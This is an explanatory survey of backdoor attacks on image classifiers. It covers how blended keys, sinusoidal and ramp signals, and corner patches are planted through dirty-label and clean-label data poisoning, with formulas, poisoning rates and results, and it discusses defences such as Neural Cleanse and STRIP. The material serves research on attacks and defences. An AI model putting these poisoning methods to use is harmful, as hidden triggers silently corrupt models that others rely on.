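# Image triggers in backdoor attacks: blended patterns, sinusoidal signals, reflections and warping fields

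## How a backdoor is planted in an image classifier

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model to give it a hidden second behaviour. An image classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary pictures correctly, so it does well on a standard test. But if a picture contains a change the attacker chose beforehand, called the trigger, the classifier outputs a class the attacker also chose. The first triggers were small patches, such as a few bright pixels in a corner. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers described four kinds of trigger that alter the whole picture: a second image mixed faintly into it, a regular pattern of light and dark stripes, a reflection like one on a window pane, and a slight geometric distortion.

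A backdoor differs from the better-known adversarial example, which is a small alteration computed for one particular image to fool a classifier that nobody has tampered with. Wang, Yao and colleagues write in *Neural Cleanse* that a backdoor attacker must first get the backdoor into the model but can then use a single trigger on arbitrary images, whereas an adversarial alteration does not carry over to other images.

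### A second rule in the same weights

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. It takes the pixel values of an image and outputs a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is its prediction. The classifiers in this literature are mostly convolutional neural networks, which process the image in layers. In the early layers, a small grid of weights called a filter slides over the image and responds wherever the pixels match a local pattern, such as an edge. Later layers combine these responses to detect larger shapes.

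The weights come from training. The trainer starts with n images x_i, their known labels y_i, and a loss function L, which gives a large number when the network assigns the correct label a low probability. Training then looks for the weights θ that make the average loss small:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

The training program takes a small random batch of images, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss on that batch, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with new batches. Images that the network currently misclassifies change the weights most. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) builds on this effect, which explains much about which backdoors work.

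Suppose an attacker takes some pictures of dogs and ships, puts a white square in the corner of each and labels them all "bird". These pictures count towards the average loss like any others, and the easiest way for the network to lower it is to learn to associate the square with "bird". The network still learns to recognise real birds, because lowering the loss on thousands of unaltered pictures requires it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) compares the result to two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that only looks for the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second overrule the first. An attacker usually cannot add a network, since the user has fixed the architecture, but the paper showed that the weights of one ordinary network could do both jobs.

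The two jobs have a compact statement, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, give in almost these symbols. Let T be the function that puts the trigger on an image, so that T(x) is the triggered version of x, and let c(y) be the class that the attacker wants for an image whose true class is y. The backdoored classifier f should then satisfy

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(T(x)) = c(y)$$

The first equation describes how the backdoor stays hidden, and the second describes the backdoor. In an all-to-one attack, c is constant, so the network assigns every triggered image to one target class. In an all-to-all attack, c(y) = y + 1, so the network classifies a triggered 3 as a 4 and has to recognise both the trigger and the true class. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) still use essentially the same definition in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, but they call the all-to-all case "untargeted",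 a word that Gu and colleagues keep for attacks in which any wrong answer will do.

The definition puts no limit on T. It can overwrite a corner, and it can equally well change every pixel a little.

### The patch in the corner

The patch of Gu and colleagues is the baseline for nearly everything later. They worked first with MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in grey tones and only 28 pixels on a side. Their network had two convolutional layers and two further layers, and without a backdoor it read 99.5% of the digits correctly. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the other was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner is dark in every unaltered image, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident. Then they picked a random share of the training images,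 made triggered copies with new labels, and added the copies to the training set. (Many later attacks replace the original image with the triggered one instead.)

In their main experiment, Gu and colleagues labeled triggered copies of one digit as another digit, and they tested all 90 such pairs. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data. In the worst of the 90 runs, 0.09% of triggered images did not receive the intended label. An all-to-all version also worked.

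MNIST makes it easy to get such striking results with one pixel. Gu and colleagues call it a toy benchmark, and a bright spot in a corner that is otherwise always black is a very clear cue. Wang and colleagues later tried a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the all-to-one setting, which is a bit harder because triggered images from all the other classes must be classified as one target class. On MNIST, 99.90% of triggered images were classified as the target. The figure was 97.40% on GTSRB, a German benchmark of colour photographs of traffic signs with 43 classes and somewhat under 40,000 training images. Accuracy on clean images fell by about a third of a percentage point in both cases. Triggered images made up between 10% and 20% of the training data, a large share by the standards of later work.

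Gu and colleagues also found filters in the first layer of the all-to-all MNIST networks that seemed to detect only the trigger. Their traffic-sign networks, which had stickers as triggers, contained no such filters, probably because the signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles. Instead, groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present. A patch suits this sort of detector because it is small and has sharp edges, and a single filter can cover much of it. It is much less clear whether a network handles a faint change spread over the entire picture in the same way.

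### Who the attacker is

Gu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls training. The user sends the data and a description of the network to a dishonest contractor, who trains the model and returns it. The user's only protection is to measure the model's accuracy on held-out images. The attacker can change the training in any way, even setting weights by hand. In some of the MNIST runs, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size and batch size before training would converge.

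An attacker who can only tamper with the training data has far less access. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assume an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can add only a few images, such as an insider on the team that collects them. They report that about 50 images among some 600,000 were enough to plant a backdoor in a face-recognition system.

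If a data-only attack succeeds, the network has learned the trigger through the victim's ordinary training procedure, so the result is evidence of what networks learn by themselves. The success of a training-control attack may be partly due to the special training. The supplement to *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of attacks and defences, lists the warping trigger as "training-controllable", but not the blended or sinusoidal triggers.

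### Counting poisoned images and successes

The in-class rate is the share of the target class that carries the trigger, and the poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set that does. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, with 5,000 in each of its ten classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). If an attacker alters 20% of the bird images and nothing else, 1,000 images carry the trigger, so the in-class rate is 20% and the poisoning rate is 2%. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, give the in-class rate, while Corallo and colleagues give the poisoning rate, so a reader who compares their figures without converting them will be off by a factor of ten. With 43 classes of equal size, an in-class rate of 20% would be a poisoning rate of less than 0.5%.

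Papers in this field also repeatedly use ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Gu and colleagues date the success of convolutional networks in image recognition to the 2012 ImageNet challenge.

Two more percentages describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test images without a trigger, and it checks the first of the two equations. The attack success rate checks the second: it is the share of triggered test images that receive the class the attacker intended. For an all-to-one attack with target class t, Turner and colleagues leave out the images that belong to t already:

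$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right]$$

The attack success rate excludes images that already belong to the target class, because classifying them correctly would count as a successful attack. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so if the target class is "bird", a perfect classifier with no backdoor would label 1,000 of the 10,000 triggered images "bird" and score 10%. Without the bird images, it scores zero. A backdoored network that labels 8,550 of the other 9,000 triggered images "bird" has an attack success rate of 95%.

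### Wrong labels and right labels

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker poisons images from other classes and relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images of the target class and keeps their correct labels. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) divides the field in the same way. The choice affects both how well the attack is concealed and what the network tends to learn from the poisoned images.

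Suppose a training image shows a ship with a trigger added and is labelled "bird". Everything visible in the picture suggests a ship, and thousands of other training images confirm that such shapes are ships. The network therefore predicts "ship" at first, and the high loss causes large updates to the weights. The trigger is the one feature that the mislabelled images share and the correctly labelled ships lack, so the network can lower the loss by associating it with "bird". Barni and colleagues write that the network has no other way to tell apart images of the same class that carry different labels. A large network can also memorise individual mislabelled images, but that would not help it label new ones "bird", so a high attack success rate on unseen images is good evidence that the network learned the trigger.

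If an image of a bird has a trigger and the label "bird", the network can classify it from the wings and beak, as it does other birds. The loss is then already low, so although the trigger also predicts the label, learning it would reduce the loss only slightly. Turner and colleagues tested this by putting the patch of Gu and colleagues on target-class images only. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes.

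Two remedies appeared in 2019. Turner and colleagues altered the poisoned bird images slightly so that they were hard for a classifier to recognise, though a person still saw birds. This made the trigger easier to learn than the birds' ordinary features. Barni and colleagues left the birds intact and poisoned a larger part of the class. They noted that enough images of the class must carry the signal for the network to learn it, but not so many that the network relies on the signal and stops learning what the class looks like, which lowers clean accuracy. The network should predict the target class whenever the signal is present, but still recognise the class without it.

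An attacker might take on the harder problem of keeping the labels correct because wrong labels are easy to spot. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images by how badly each one fitted its label. The set contained 100 dirty-label poisons. About 20 of them were among the 300 worst-fitting images, compared with fewer than one expected by chance, and many of these were plainly mislabelled to a human eye.

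### Instruments for examining a network

Researchers who set out to detect or remove backdoors also produced a small set of instruments for finding out what a network has learned.

Neural Cleanse, the method of Wang and colleagues, searches, for each class, for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign nearly all clean images to that class. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the rest, it is probably the target of a backdoor. The patch it finds may differ from the attacker's. In a face-recognition network with a 576-pixel trigger, it found a patch less than a third of that size that worked about as well.

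Patch backdoors tend to use neurons that clean images leave idle, so pruning targets those neurons. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) ran clean images through a network and deleted neurons from its last convolutional layer, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images began to drop. They combined pruning with fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean images, because pruning alone fails when the backdoor and the normal behaviour share the same neurons.

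*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) examines a single incoming image without changing the network. It blends the image with many others drawn at random and measures the entropy of the predictions, or how widely they scatter over the classes. In the paper's MNIST example, when an 8 was blended with other digits, the predictions varied if the 8 was clean but were always 7, the target class, if it carried the trigger.

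*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes how strongly each response map in the last convolutional layer affects the score of a chosen class, then adds up the maps with those weights and keeps only the positive part. This gives a coarse heat map of the image regions behind a decision. The method was not made for backdoors, but on an image with a patch trigger one would expect the hot spot to lie on the patch.

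Nguyen and Tran, who propose an attack themselves, argue that all earlier defences assume the trigger is a patch. This description fits Neural Cleanse, which is designed to look for a small area, but it fits STRIP rather badly. Gao and colleagues present it as an advantage of STRIP that it works regardless of the trigger's size. STRIP assumes instead that the trigger overrides everything else in the picture. Pruning relies on an assumption about idle neurons, whatever the trigger's shape. These defences can therefore fail on a whole-image trigger for quite different reasons.

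### Four operations on a whole image

A patch overwrites a few pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. Each of the four whole-image families uses a different elementary operation as T.

| Family | Operation | What happens to each pixel | Labels in the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended pattern (2017) | Mix | It becomes a weighted average of itself and the matching pixel of a second picture | Changed to the target class |
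| Sinusoidal signal (2019) | Add a wave | It gains or loses some brightness, in a regular rhythm across the image | Correct labels kept |
| Reflection (2020) | Add a second scene | It picks up some light from another scene, as if through glass | Correct labels kept |
| Warping field (2021) | Move pixels | It takes its value from a nearby point of the same image | Changed to the target class |

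## Blended patterns (2017)

Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's network and can only add a few labelled pictures to the training data. People on the victim's side may look through those pictures, so the trigger should be hard to notice. The attacker faintly blends a second picture, which the paper calls the key, into the whole of each added picture instead of pasting on a patch.

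### Mixing two pictures

Let x be the original image, k the key at the same size, and α the blend ratio, a number between 0 and 1. Every pixel of the triggered image is a weighted average of the two:

$$T(x) = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness). If a pixel has the value 100 and the key has the value 200 at the same position, a blend ratio of 0.2 changes the pixel to 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120. A ratio of 0.02 changes it to 4 + 98 = 102, which is too small a change to see. A blend ratio of α changes a pixel of value x by α(k − x), where k is the key's value, so the change is at most 51 levels at a ratio of 0.2 and about 5 levels at 0.02.

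Blending also multiplies the contrast of the original image by 1 − α. For example, if two neighbouring pixels have values of 100 and 200 and the key is 200 at both, blending at α = 0.2 changes them to 120 and 200, so their difference falls from 100 to 80. A blended image therefore gives a network two possible cues, the key and a slightly washed-out look, and the formula alone doesn't determine which one the network will learn.

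Chen and colleagues tried a cartoon of Hello Kitty and random noise as keys, with each pixel value in the noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 255. At a blend ratio of 0.2, they could clearly see Hello Kitty, like a watermark, but the noise was still hard to notice. They judged this by looking at example images themselves; controlled tests with viewers came later, with the warping trigger.

The attacker can use one blend ratio for the poisoned training images and another when activating the backdoor. A low ratio in training makes the poisoned images harder to spot. At test time the attacker may be able to risk a more visible key.

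### The face-recognition experiment

Chen and colleagues used YouTube Aligned Face, a collection of video frames with the faces aligned to a standard position. They removed everyone with fewer than 100 images, which left 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. They set some of these images aside for the attacker to poison, so that no poisoned image came from a picture in the victim's training set. They then trained DeepID, a nine-layer network that takes images of 47 by 55 pixels, from scratch. Without poison, it identified 97.83% of the test faces.

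For each run they drew n faces from the attacker's share, blended the key into each and labelled them all with the name of one randomly chosen person, which makes this a dirty-label attack. After training they blended the key into all the clean faces and counted how many the network identified as the target person. They counted an identification only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85, so the success rates are somewhat conservative.

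| Key | Ratio in training | Ratio at test | 115 poisoned images | 230 | 577 | 1,154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.1 | 37.26% | 48.03% | 92.96% | 94.01% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.2 | 83.00% | 91.79% | 99.89% | 99.92% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 0.1 | 24.20% | 58.67% | 83.69% | 94.19% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 0.2 | 75.44% | 95.70% | 99.61% | 99.99% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.38% | 8.69% | 27.96% | 44.90% |
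| Random noise | 0.1 | 0.2 | 38.48% | 53.77% | 85.92% | 95.63% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 0.5 | 68.88% | 96.74% | 99.87% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.83% | 5.06% | 6.80% | 14.17% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 53.74% | 74.70% | 75.02% | 93.15% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97.43% | 99.92% | 99.97% | 100% |

The second row has the most striking figure. With 115 poisoned images, each carrying Hello Kitty at a strength of 2%, the network assigned 83.00% of all faces to the target person once the key was at 20%. (The smaller figure of about 50 images, mentioned earlier, comes from the same paper's tests with pictures of glasses.)

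The poison's share of the target's class is a better guide to its effect than its share of the whole data set, of which 115 images is about 0.02%. The average person in the collection has about 470 images, so for a target of average size, the poison would make up a fifth or more of the images filed under that name. In each pass through the data, the training program drew 90 images per person to even out the numbers. On this estimate, about 18 of the target's 90 would have carried the key, always with the same name attached.

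Perhaps more surprisingly, a network can learn to detect a change of five levels or fewer per pixel. A blended key changes each pixel less than a patch does, but it covers thousands of pixels instead of a few and always has the same layout. If a network adds up many pixels with weights that match this layout, the small shifts accumulate, while much of the ordinary variation between faces cancels out because it does not follow the layout. This is a general explanation of how a weak known pattern can be detected, and Chen and colleagues did not look inside the network to check whether it applied.

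They also compared the blended keys with a much easier task. The key was a single photograph of one person, and the attacker added five copies with slight random noise, labeled with another person's name. These five copies gave a 100% success rate in each of ten repetitions. The network has to learn only one face in this task, whereas a blended key has to override whichever face it is mixed with.

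At a test ratio of 0.2 and with 115 poisoned images, the Hello Kitty key succeeded on 75% to 83% of faces and the noise key on 38% to 54%, although the noise had been stronger in training. The size of the pixel changes therefore does not explain the difference. DeepID evidently learned to recognize large cartoon shapes more easily than fine random speckle.

Chen and colleagues also tested wrong keys, meaning patterns other than the one used in training. The success rate was 0%, even though they dropped the requirement of 0.85 probability for this test. The network must have learned something about the key itself, because a wrong key fades the face just as much as the right one at the same blend ratio. If the washed-out look alone had set off the backdoor, wrong keys should have worked too.

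Clean accuracy stayed above 97% in every run with up to 577 poisoned images. The largest drop, to 95.59%, came with 1,154 Hello Kitty images at a ratio of 0.02. The target is one person among 1,283, so errors on that person's own test pictures could account for less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the rest must come from other people's faces. A face with 2% Hello Kitty is almost an ordinary face with the wrong label, and training on more than a thousand of these probably makes the network misclassify faces it would otherwise get right. Consistent with this, clean accuracy was higher at the stronger of the two training ratios for both keys and every number of poisoned images, though sometimes by very little.

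### Weak in training, strong at test

A simplified classifier shows why a key that the network has only met faintly works better when it is stronger. Let m(x) be the score of the target person minus the score of the person really in the picture, so that the target wins whenever m is positive. If this margin were a linear function of the pixels, plus a constant, then blending two images would blend their margins in the same proportion:

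$$m(T(x)) = \alpha\, m(k) + (1-\alpha)\, m(x)$$

Suppose a clean face has a margin of −3 and training has given the key picture a margin of +27. At a blend ratio of 0.1, the two contributions cancel. At 0.2, the margin is 5.4 − 2.4 = 3, so the model predicts the target, and the margin rises to 12 at 0.5. Raising the ratio helps the attacker by both adding evidence for the target and removing evidence for the real person.

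At a ratio of 1, no face remains in the image, so the margin is that of the key alone. Chen and colleagues' poisoned networks always classified the unblended key images as the target person, although no training image had contained more than 20% of the key. This result was not guaranteed, because DeepID is not linear, but it fits the rest of the table, where a higher test ratio raised the success rate in every comparison.

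The best training ratio is harder to predict. When the noise key was at 0.1 at test time, networks that had trained with it at 0.2 did worse than those that had trained at 0.1, by 14% to 45% with 1,154 images. At a test ratio of 0.5 and with 115 images, the stronger training key did much better. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, worked out a theory of this trade-off for linear classifiers with two classes. Their attacker adds a fixed pattern at strength α to some training images and relabels them. For one common loss function, the squared error, the weight w that the classifier ends up giving to the pattern is approximately

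$$w(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

where A, B and C are positive numbers that depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the training settings. For small α the weight grows with the strength of the pattern. For large α it shrinks again, roughly as 1/α. A very strong pattern needs only a tiny weight to get the poisoned images classified as their labels demand, and after that training has little reason to increase it. The attack success rate, in turn, is

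$$\Phi\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\, w - u}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here u is the weight on the real difference between the classes, σ is the spread of the scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. A stronger test trigger always helps as long as w is positive, but a stronger training trigger helps only up to a point.

The theory also predicts that clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger, as it did in the DeepID runs. Flynn and colleagues found both effects in a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned by a 2-by-2-pixel patch in a corner. Neither the theory nor the experiment covers a blended key, which also fades the image underneath, so the comparison with the 2017 results is an analogy.

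Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) showed in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* that attacks with a fixed trigger become fragile when the test trigger differs from the one used in training. A higher blend ratio at test time is a special case of this mismatch because it strengthens the key without changing its shape or position.

Brightening the whole image can nearly erase a blended key. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) examined a detection method that looks for images whose predicted class stays the same when all pixel values are multiplied and capped at the maximum. They used factors of up to 12, and in one CIFAR-10 example the blended key had practically vanished at a factor of 7. The pixel from the start of this section has the value 120 with the key and 100 without it, and tripling either value takes it past the maximum of 255, so both end up at 255.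 On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 at picking out patch-poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and 0.50 at picking out blended ones.

### A network that had already learned its features

Chen and colleagues repeated some of the attacks on VGG-Face, a 38-layer network that its makers had trained on 2.6 million pictures of 2,622 celebrities. They kept the first 37 layers fixed and trained only a new last layer on the poisoned data, to see whether a victim with a large stock of clean data would be safer. The test also provides information about the network's features. The fixed layers turn each image into a list of numbers, and training on the poisoned data does not change how they do this. The last layer only computes weighted sums of those numbers, so it can learn a backdoor only if blending in the key already shifts them in a way that a weighted sum can detect,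 regardless of who is in the picture.

The noise key, which had been the harder of the two to teach to DeepID, was extremely easy to teach to VGG-Face. At ratios of 0.2 in training and 0.5 at test, 11 poisoned images gave a success rate of 99.86%. DeepID had reached 97.43% at the same ratios with 115 images, the smallest number in that table. The Hello Kitty key was several times harder to teach to VGG-Face than to DeepID. At 0.05 in training and 0.2 at test, VGG-Face needed 1,154 images to reach 92.70%, while DeepID had reached 95.70% with 230.

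The pretrained layers may already have separated noisy faces from clean ones. If they respond to speckle in much the same way on every face, the last layer needs only a few examples to link that response to a label. A faint cartoon may affect the same layers like a change of lighting or background, which a good face recogniser has learned to ignore. If so, how easily the model learns a trigger depends partly on its pretraining.

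The experiment cannot prove it, because the noise was four times as strong as the cartoon in training and two and a half times as strong at test. That difference could explain some or all of the noise's advantage on VGG-Face. Each key was blended at the same ratios for both networks, but VGG-Face takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and DeepID takes images of 47 by 55. If the key was added before the images were resized, shrinking them for DeepID would have averaged away much of the fine noise and left the large shapes of Hello Kitty intact. That would make noise a poor key for DeepID and a better one for VGG-Face, whatever the pretrained layers had learned. Runs with both keys at the same ratios and the same image size would have separated these explanations. Chen and colleagues conclude only that pretraining makes some keys harder to plant and may make others easier.

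### The standard form

Later studies mostly use the blended attack as a standard baseline. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, blend in Hello Kitty at a ratio of 0.2 and describe their settings as common in the literature. They define the trigger with a single blend ratio, so there is no separate, fainter key for training. They also poison many more images, altering 10% of the training set, or 5,000 images for CIFAR-10.

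Under these conditions the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 83.98% for a ResNet-18 and 87.08% for a VGG-19. Across three data sets and both networks it ranged from 81% to 91%, and a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels had a higher success rate in every case. Networks without a backdoor assigned the same images to the target class at about the rate expected by chance, so the blended picture did not simply resemble that class.

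Other groups report higher figures for the same attack. Pal and colleagues, also using a ResNet-18 and 10% poison, report 100% on CIFAR-10 and 99.84% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They turned off data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering training images, because it can weaken a backdoor. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the ready-made version from BackdoorBench, poisoned 5% of the images, and reports 97.29% on photographs of dog breeds and 93.48% on photographs of food. Abad and colleagues, by contrast, started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them for at most 20 further passes through the data. Because the procedures differ so much, a gap of ten or fifteen points between two papers is weak evidence about the trigger.

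Another result from Abad and colleagues qualifies the 0% for wrong keys. For each image, they searched for a change of at most 32 levels per pixel that would push a backdoored network towards the target class and shift its inner activations in the same direction as the key does. On the ResNet-18 with the Hello Kitty backdoor, 99.53% of these searches succeeded on CIFAR-10, with patterns that look nothing like Hello Kitty. A wrong key can therefore work if it is computed for the image. It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to the backdoor, because the search is similar to making an adversarial example, which needs no backdoor to work.

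## Sinusoidal signals with correct labels (2019)

Every poisoned face in the blended attack has the wrong name on it, which can give the poison away however faint the key is. Barni and colleagues set out to plant a backdoor with a clean-label attack instead. Their attacker adds a faint fixed signal v to some of the training images of the target class t. At test time the attacker adds the signal to an image x of any other class, and the attack succeeds if

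$$f(x+v) = t$$

The attacker doesn't know the network and can alter only some of the images in one class, the target class. Because all the poisoned images come from that class, the attacker doesn't need to decide during poisoning which other classes to attack later.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Barni and colleagues want the signal to be sufficient, but not necessary, for the network to predict the target class. Whether training achieves this depends heavily on the in-class rate.

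If the target class is "bird" and only a few bird images carry the signal, learning the signal does little to reduce the network's training error. In the experiments with handwritten digits, the attack success rate dropped quickly once fewer than 20% of the target-class images carried the signal.

The opposite extreme is an in-class rate of 100%. Alberti and colleagues (2018), in *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, changed a single pixel in every training image of one class. If the class is birds, every bird in the training set has the altered pixel and no other image does, so the pixel's absence rules out "bird". The network then misclassifies ordinary birds too. Barni and colleagues note that Alberti and colleagues wanted this effect, but *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) counts it as a major drawback. A victim who measures clean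 accuracy for each class would notice it immediately.

At an in-class rate of 30%, most birds lack the signal, so the network cannot treat its absence as evidence against "bird". Every image with the signal is a bird, so its presence is a reliable cue. However, unlike in a dirty-label attack, the training set has no image whose content conflicts with the signal, such as a ship with the signal. A network can therefore fit the training data equally well whether it gives the signal a large or a small weight.

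### A ramp, a triangle and a wave

Barni and colleagues used three signals. Let i be a pixel's row, j its column, m the number of columns, and Δ the signal's strength in grey levels, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Signal | v(i, j) |
|---|---|
| Ramp | jΔ/m |
| Triangle | jΔ/m in the left half, (m − j)Δ/m in the right half |
| Sinusoid | Δ sin(2πjf/m) |

None of the formulas depends on i, so every row receives the same change. The ramp brightens the image steadily from left to right, up to Δ at the right edge. The triangle rises to Δ/2 in the middle and falls again. The sinusoid makes vertical stripes, and f is the number of complete light-dark cycles across the image.

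The ramp suits MNIST because the digits stand on a nearly uniform dark background. With 28 columns and Δ = 30, each column is only about one level brighter than the one before, which a person will hardly notice. The ramp is still a clear cue for a network, like the bright corner pixel in the experiments of Gu and colleagues, because those background pixels are otherwise almost always black. It also only adds brightness, whereas a sinusoid would lose its dark half on a black background because a pixel cannot go below 0.

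The network had difficulty detecting the ramp on traffic signs, which Barni and colleagues attributed to the complex, textured images. Photographs also contain many gradual changes in brightness, such as a shadow across half the sign, and a ramp may resemble these. The researchers therefore switched to the sinusoid, with Δ = 20 and f = 6, and applied it equally to all three colour channels. They judged it almost invisible.

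### How a faint wave adds up

The traffic-sign images were 32 pixels wide and 32 high. With f = 6, one cycle takes 32/6 ≈ 5.3 pixels. The first eight columns change by about +18, +14, −8, −20, −8, +14, +18 and 0 levels, and no pixel anywhere changes by more than 20. The norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, measures the total size of the signal. Since the square of a sine averages one half over whole cycles,

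$$\|v\| = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{32 \times 32}{2}} = 20 \times 22.6 \approx 453$$

grey levels in each colour channel. A white patch of 3 by 3 pixels on a mid-grey background changes nine pixels by 127 levels each, which gives a norm of 381. The wave is therefore a change of similar total size, spread over 1,024 pixels.

A simple detector for the wave multiplies each pixel by the value of v at that position and adds up the products:

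$$s(x) = \sum_{i,j} v(i,j)\,x(i,j)$$

Adding the wave to an image always raises s by ‖v‖², about 205,000. If the pixels of ordinary images varied independently with standard deviation σ, s would have a standard deviation of σ‖v‖, and the wave would shift it by ‖v‖/σ standard deviations. For σ = 60 this is 453/60 ≈ 7.5, far more than chance would produce. The largest change at a single pixel, 20 levels, is only a third of a standard deviation, but the small shifts add up in the sum, as they would for a blended key.

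Real pixels are not independent, as neighbours tend to have similar values. This makes the wave easier to detect, because a smooth stretch of sky contributes almost equally to the light and dark stripes, and the two contributions cancel. It makes a ramp harder to detect, because a gradual shadow can raise or lower the sum across the whole image. On a 32-by-32 image, a ramp with Δ = 30 has a norm of about 567, which is larger than the wave's, yet the ramp could easily be harder to detect in a photograph.

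The formula fixes the number of cycles, not the width of the stripes. On an image 224 pixels wide, a common size for ImageNet photographs, f = 6 gives a period of about 37 pixels, and the largest difference between neighbouring columns falls from about 22 levels to about 3. A filter five pixels wide covers nearly a whole cycle on the small image but only a small fraction of one on the large image. Stripes of the original width in pixels would require f = 42. The triggers in two papers may therefore be quite different even if both report "Δ = 20, f = 6".

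### Results on handwritten digits

For MNIST, Barni and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers, and it reached 99% accuracy without an attack. They added the ramp to between 20% and 40% of one digit's training images, always at a strength of 30. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the other nine digits, for four target digits and four test strengths.

| Target | In-class rate | Test strength 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
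|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 77% | 83% | 91% | 93% |
| 2 | 30% | 71% | 79% | 88% | 92% |
| 2 | 40% | 85% | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| 4 | 20% | 23% | 27% | 34% | 44% |
| 4 | 30% | 67% | 75% | 86% | 90% |
| 4 | 40% | 69% | 77% | 88% | 92% |
| 7 | 20% | 28% | 35% | 45% | 55% |
| 7 | 30% | 49% | 61% | 77% | 87% |
| 7 | 40% | 70% | 77% | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 20% | 67% | 75% | 86% | 89% |
| 9 | 30% | 73% | 79% | 88% | 92% |
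| 9 | 40% | 91% | 95% | 99% | 99% |

A backdoor is clearly possible without wrong labels, but its success depends heavily on the target. At an in-class rate of 20% and equal signal strength in training and testing, the attack worked on 77% of images when the target was 2 and on 23% when it was 4. Raising the rate to 30% nearly tripled the success rate for 4 but slightly lowered it for 2, so small differences between results probably mean little. A stronger ramp at test time raised the success rate in every row, as a stronger key did in the blended attack.

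Clean accuracy stayed above 97% even at an in-class rate of 40%. The experiments therefore show the failure at low rates but not the one at high rates. In their conference slides, Barni and colleagues ask why the attacker shouldn't poison the whole class, given that higher rates work better. The evidence for an upper limit comes from Alberti and colleagues.

Barni and colleagues conclude that an attacker who keeps the labels correct needs an order of magnitude more poisoned data, and they compare their rates with the 1% to 4% of an earlier dirty-label attack. The two sets of percentages may have different denominators, however. On MNIST, poisoning 40% of one class alters about 2,400 images, or 4% of the whole training set. If the earlier figures are shares of the whole training set, the two attacks altered about the same proportion of it.

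### Results on traffic signs

The traffic-sign experiment trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on the 16 largest classes of GTSRB, with about 1,000 images each. The attacker added the wave, at a strength of 20, to 20% of the target class's training images, which is about 200 images, or roughly 1.25% of the training set. The column headings come from the slides of Barni and colleagues.

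| Target sign | Test strength 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (class 1) | 73% | 81% | 79% | 83% |
| Speed limit (class 3) | 39% | 62% | 76% | 87% |
| Prohibition (class 7) | 52% | 71% | 83% | 93% |
| Danger (class 13) | 26% | 48% | 60% | 78% |

These figures overstate the attack's success, because each is an average over only the seven most easily attacked of the 15 other classes. If the attack had never worked on the other eight, the first figure of 73% would fall to 34% over all 15 classes, assuming equal class sizes, and the 26% for the danger sign would fall to 12%. The true averages lie between these limits and the published numbers. When the target was the 50 km/h sign, the other speed limits were generally the easiest to attack, because they already resemble the target and the wave has less contrary evidence to outweigh.

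Barni and colleagues conclude that the network learns the wave, but in many cases the wave must be rather strong at test time to change the decision. The table supports this conclusion, since for class 3 the same trained network went from 39% to 87% when only the test signal changed. Poisoning a larger share of the target class hardly improved the results.

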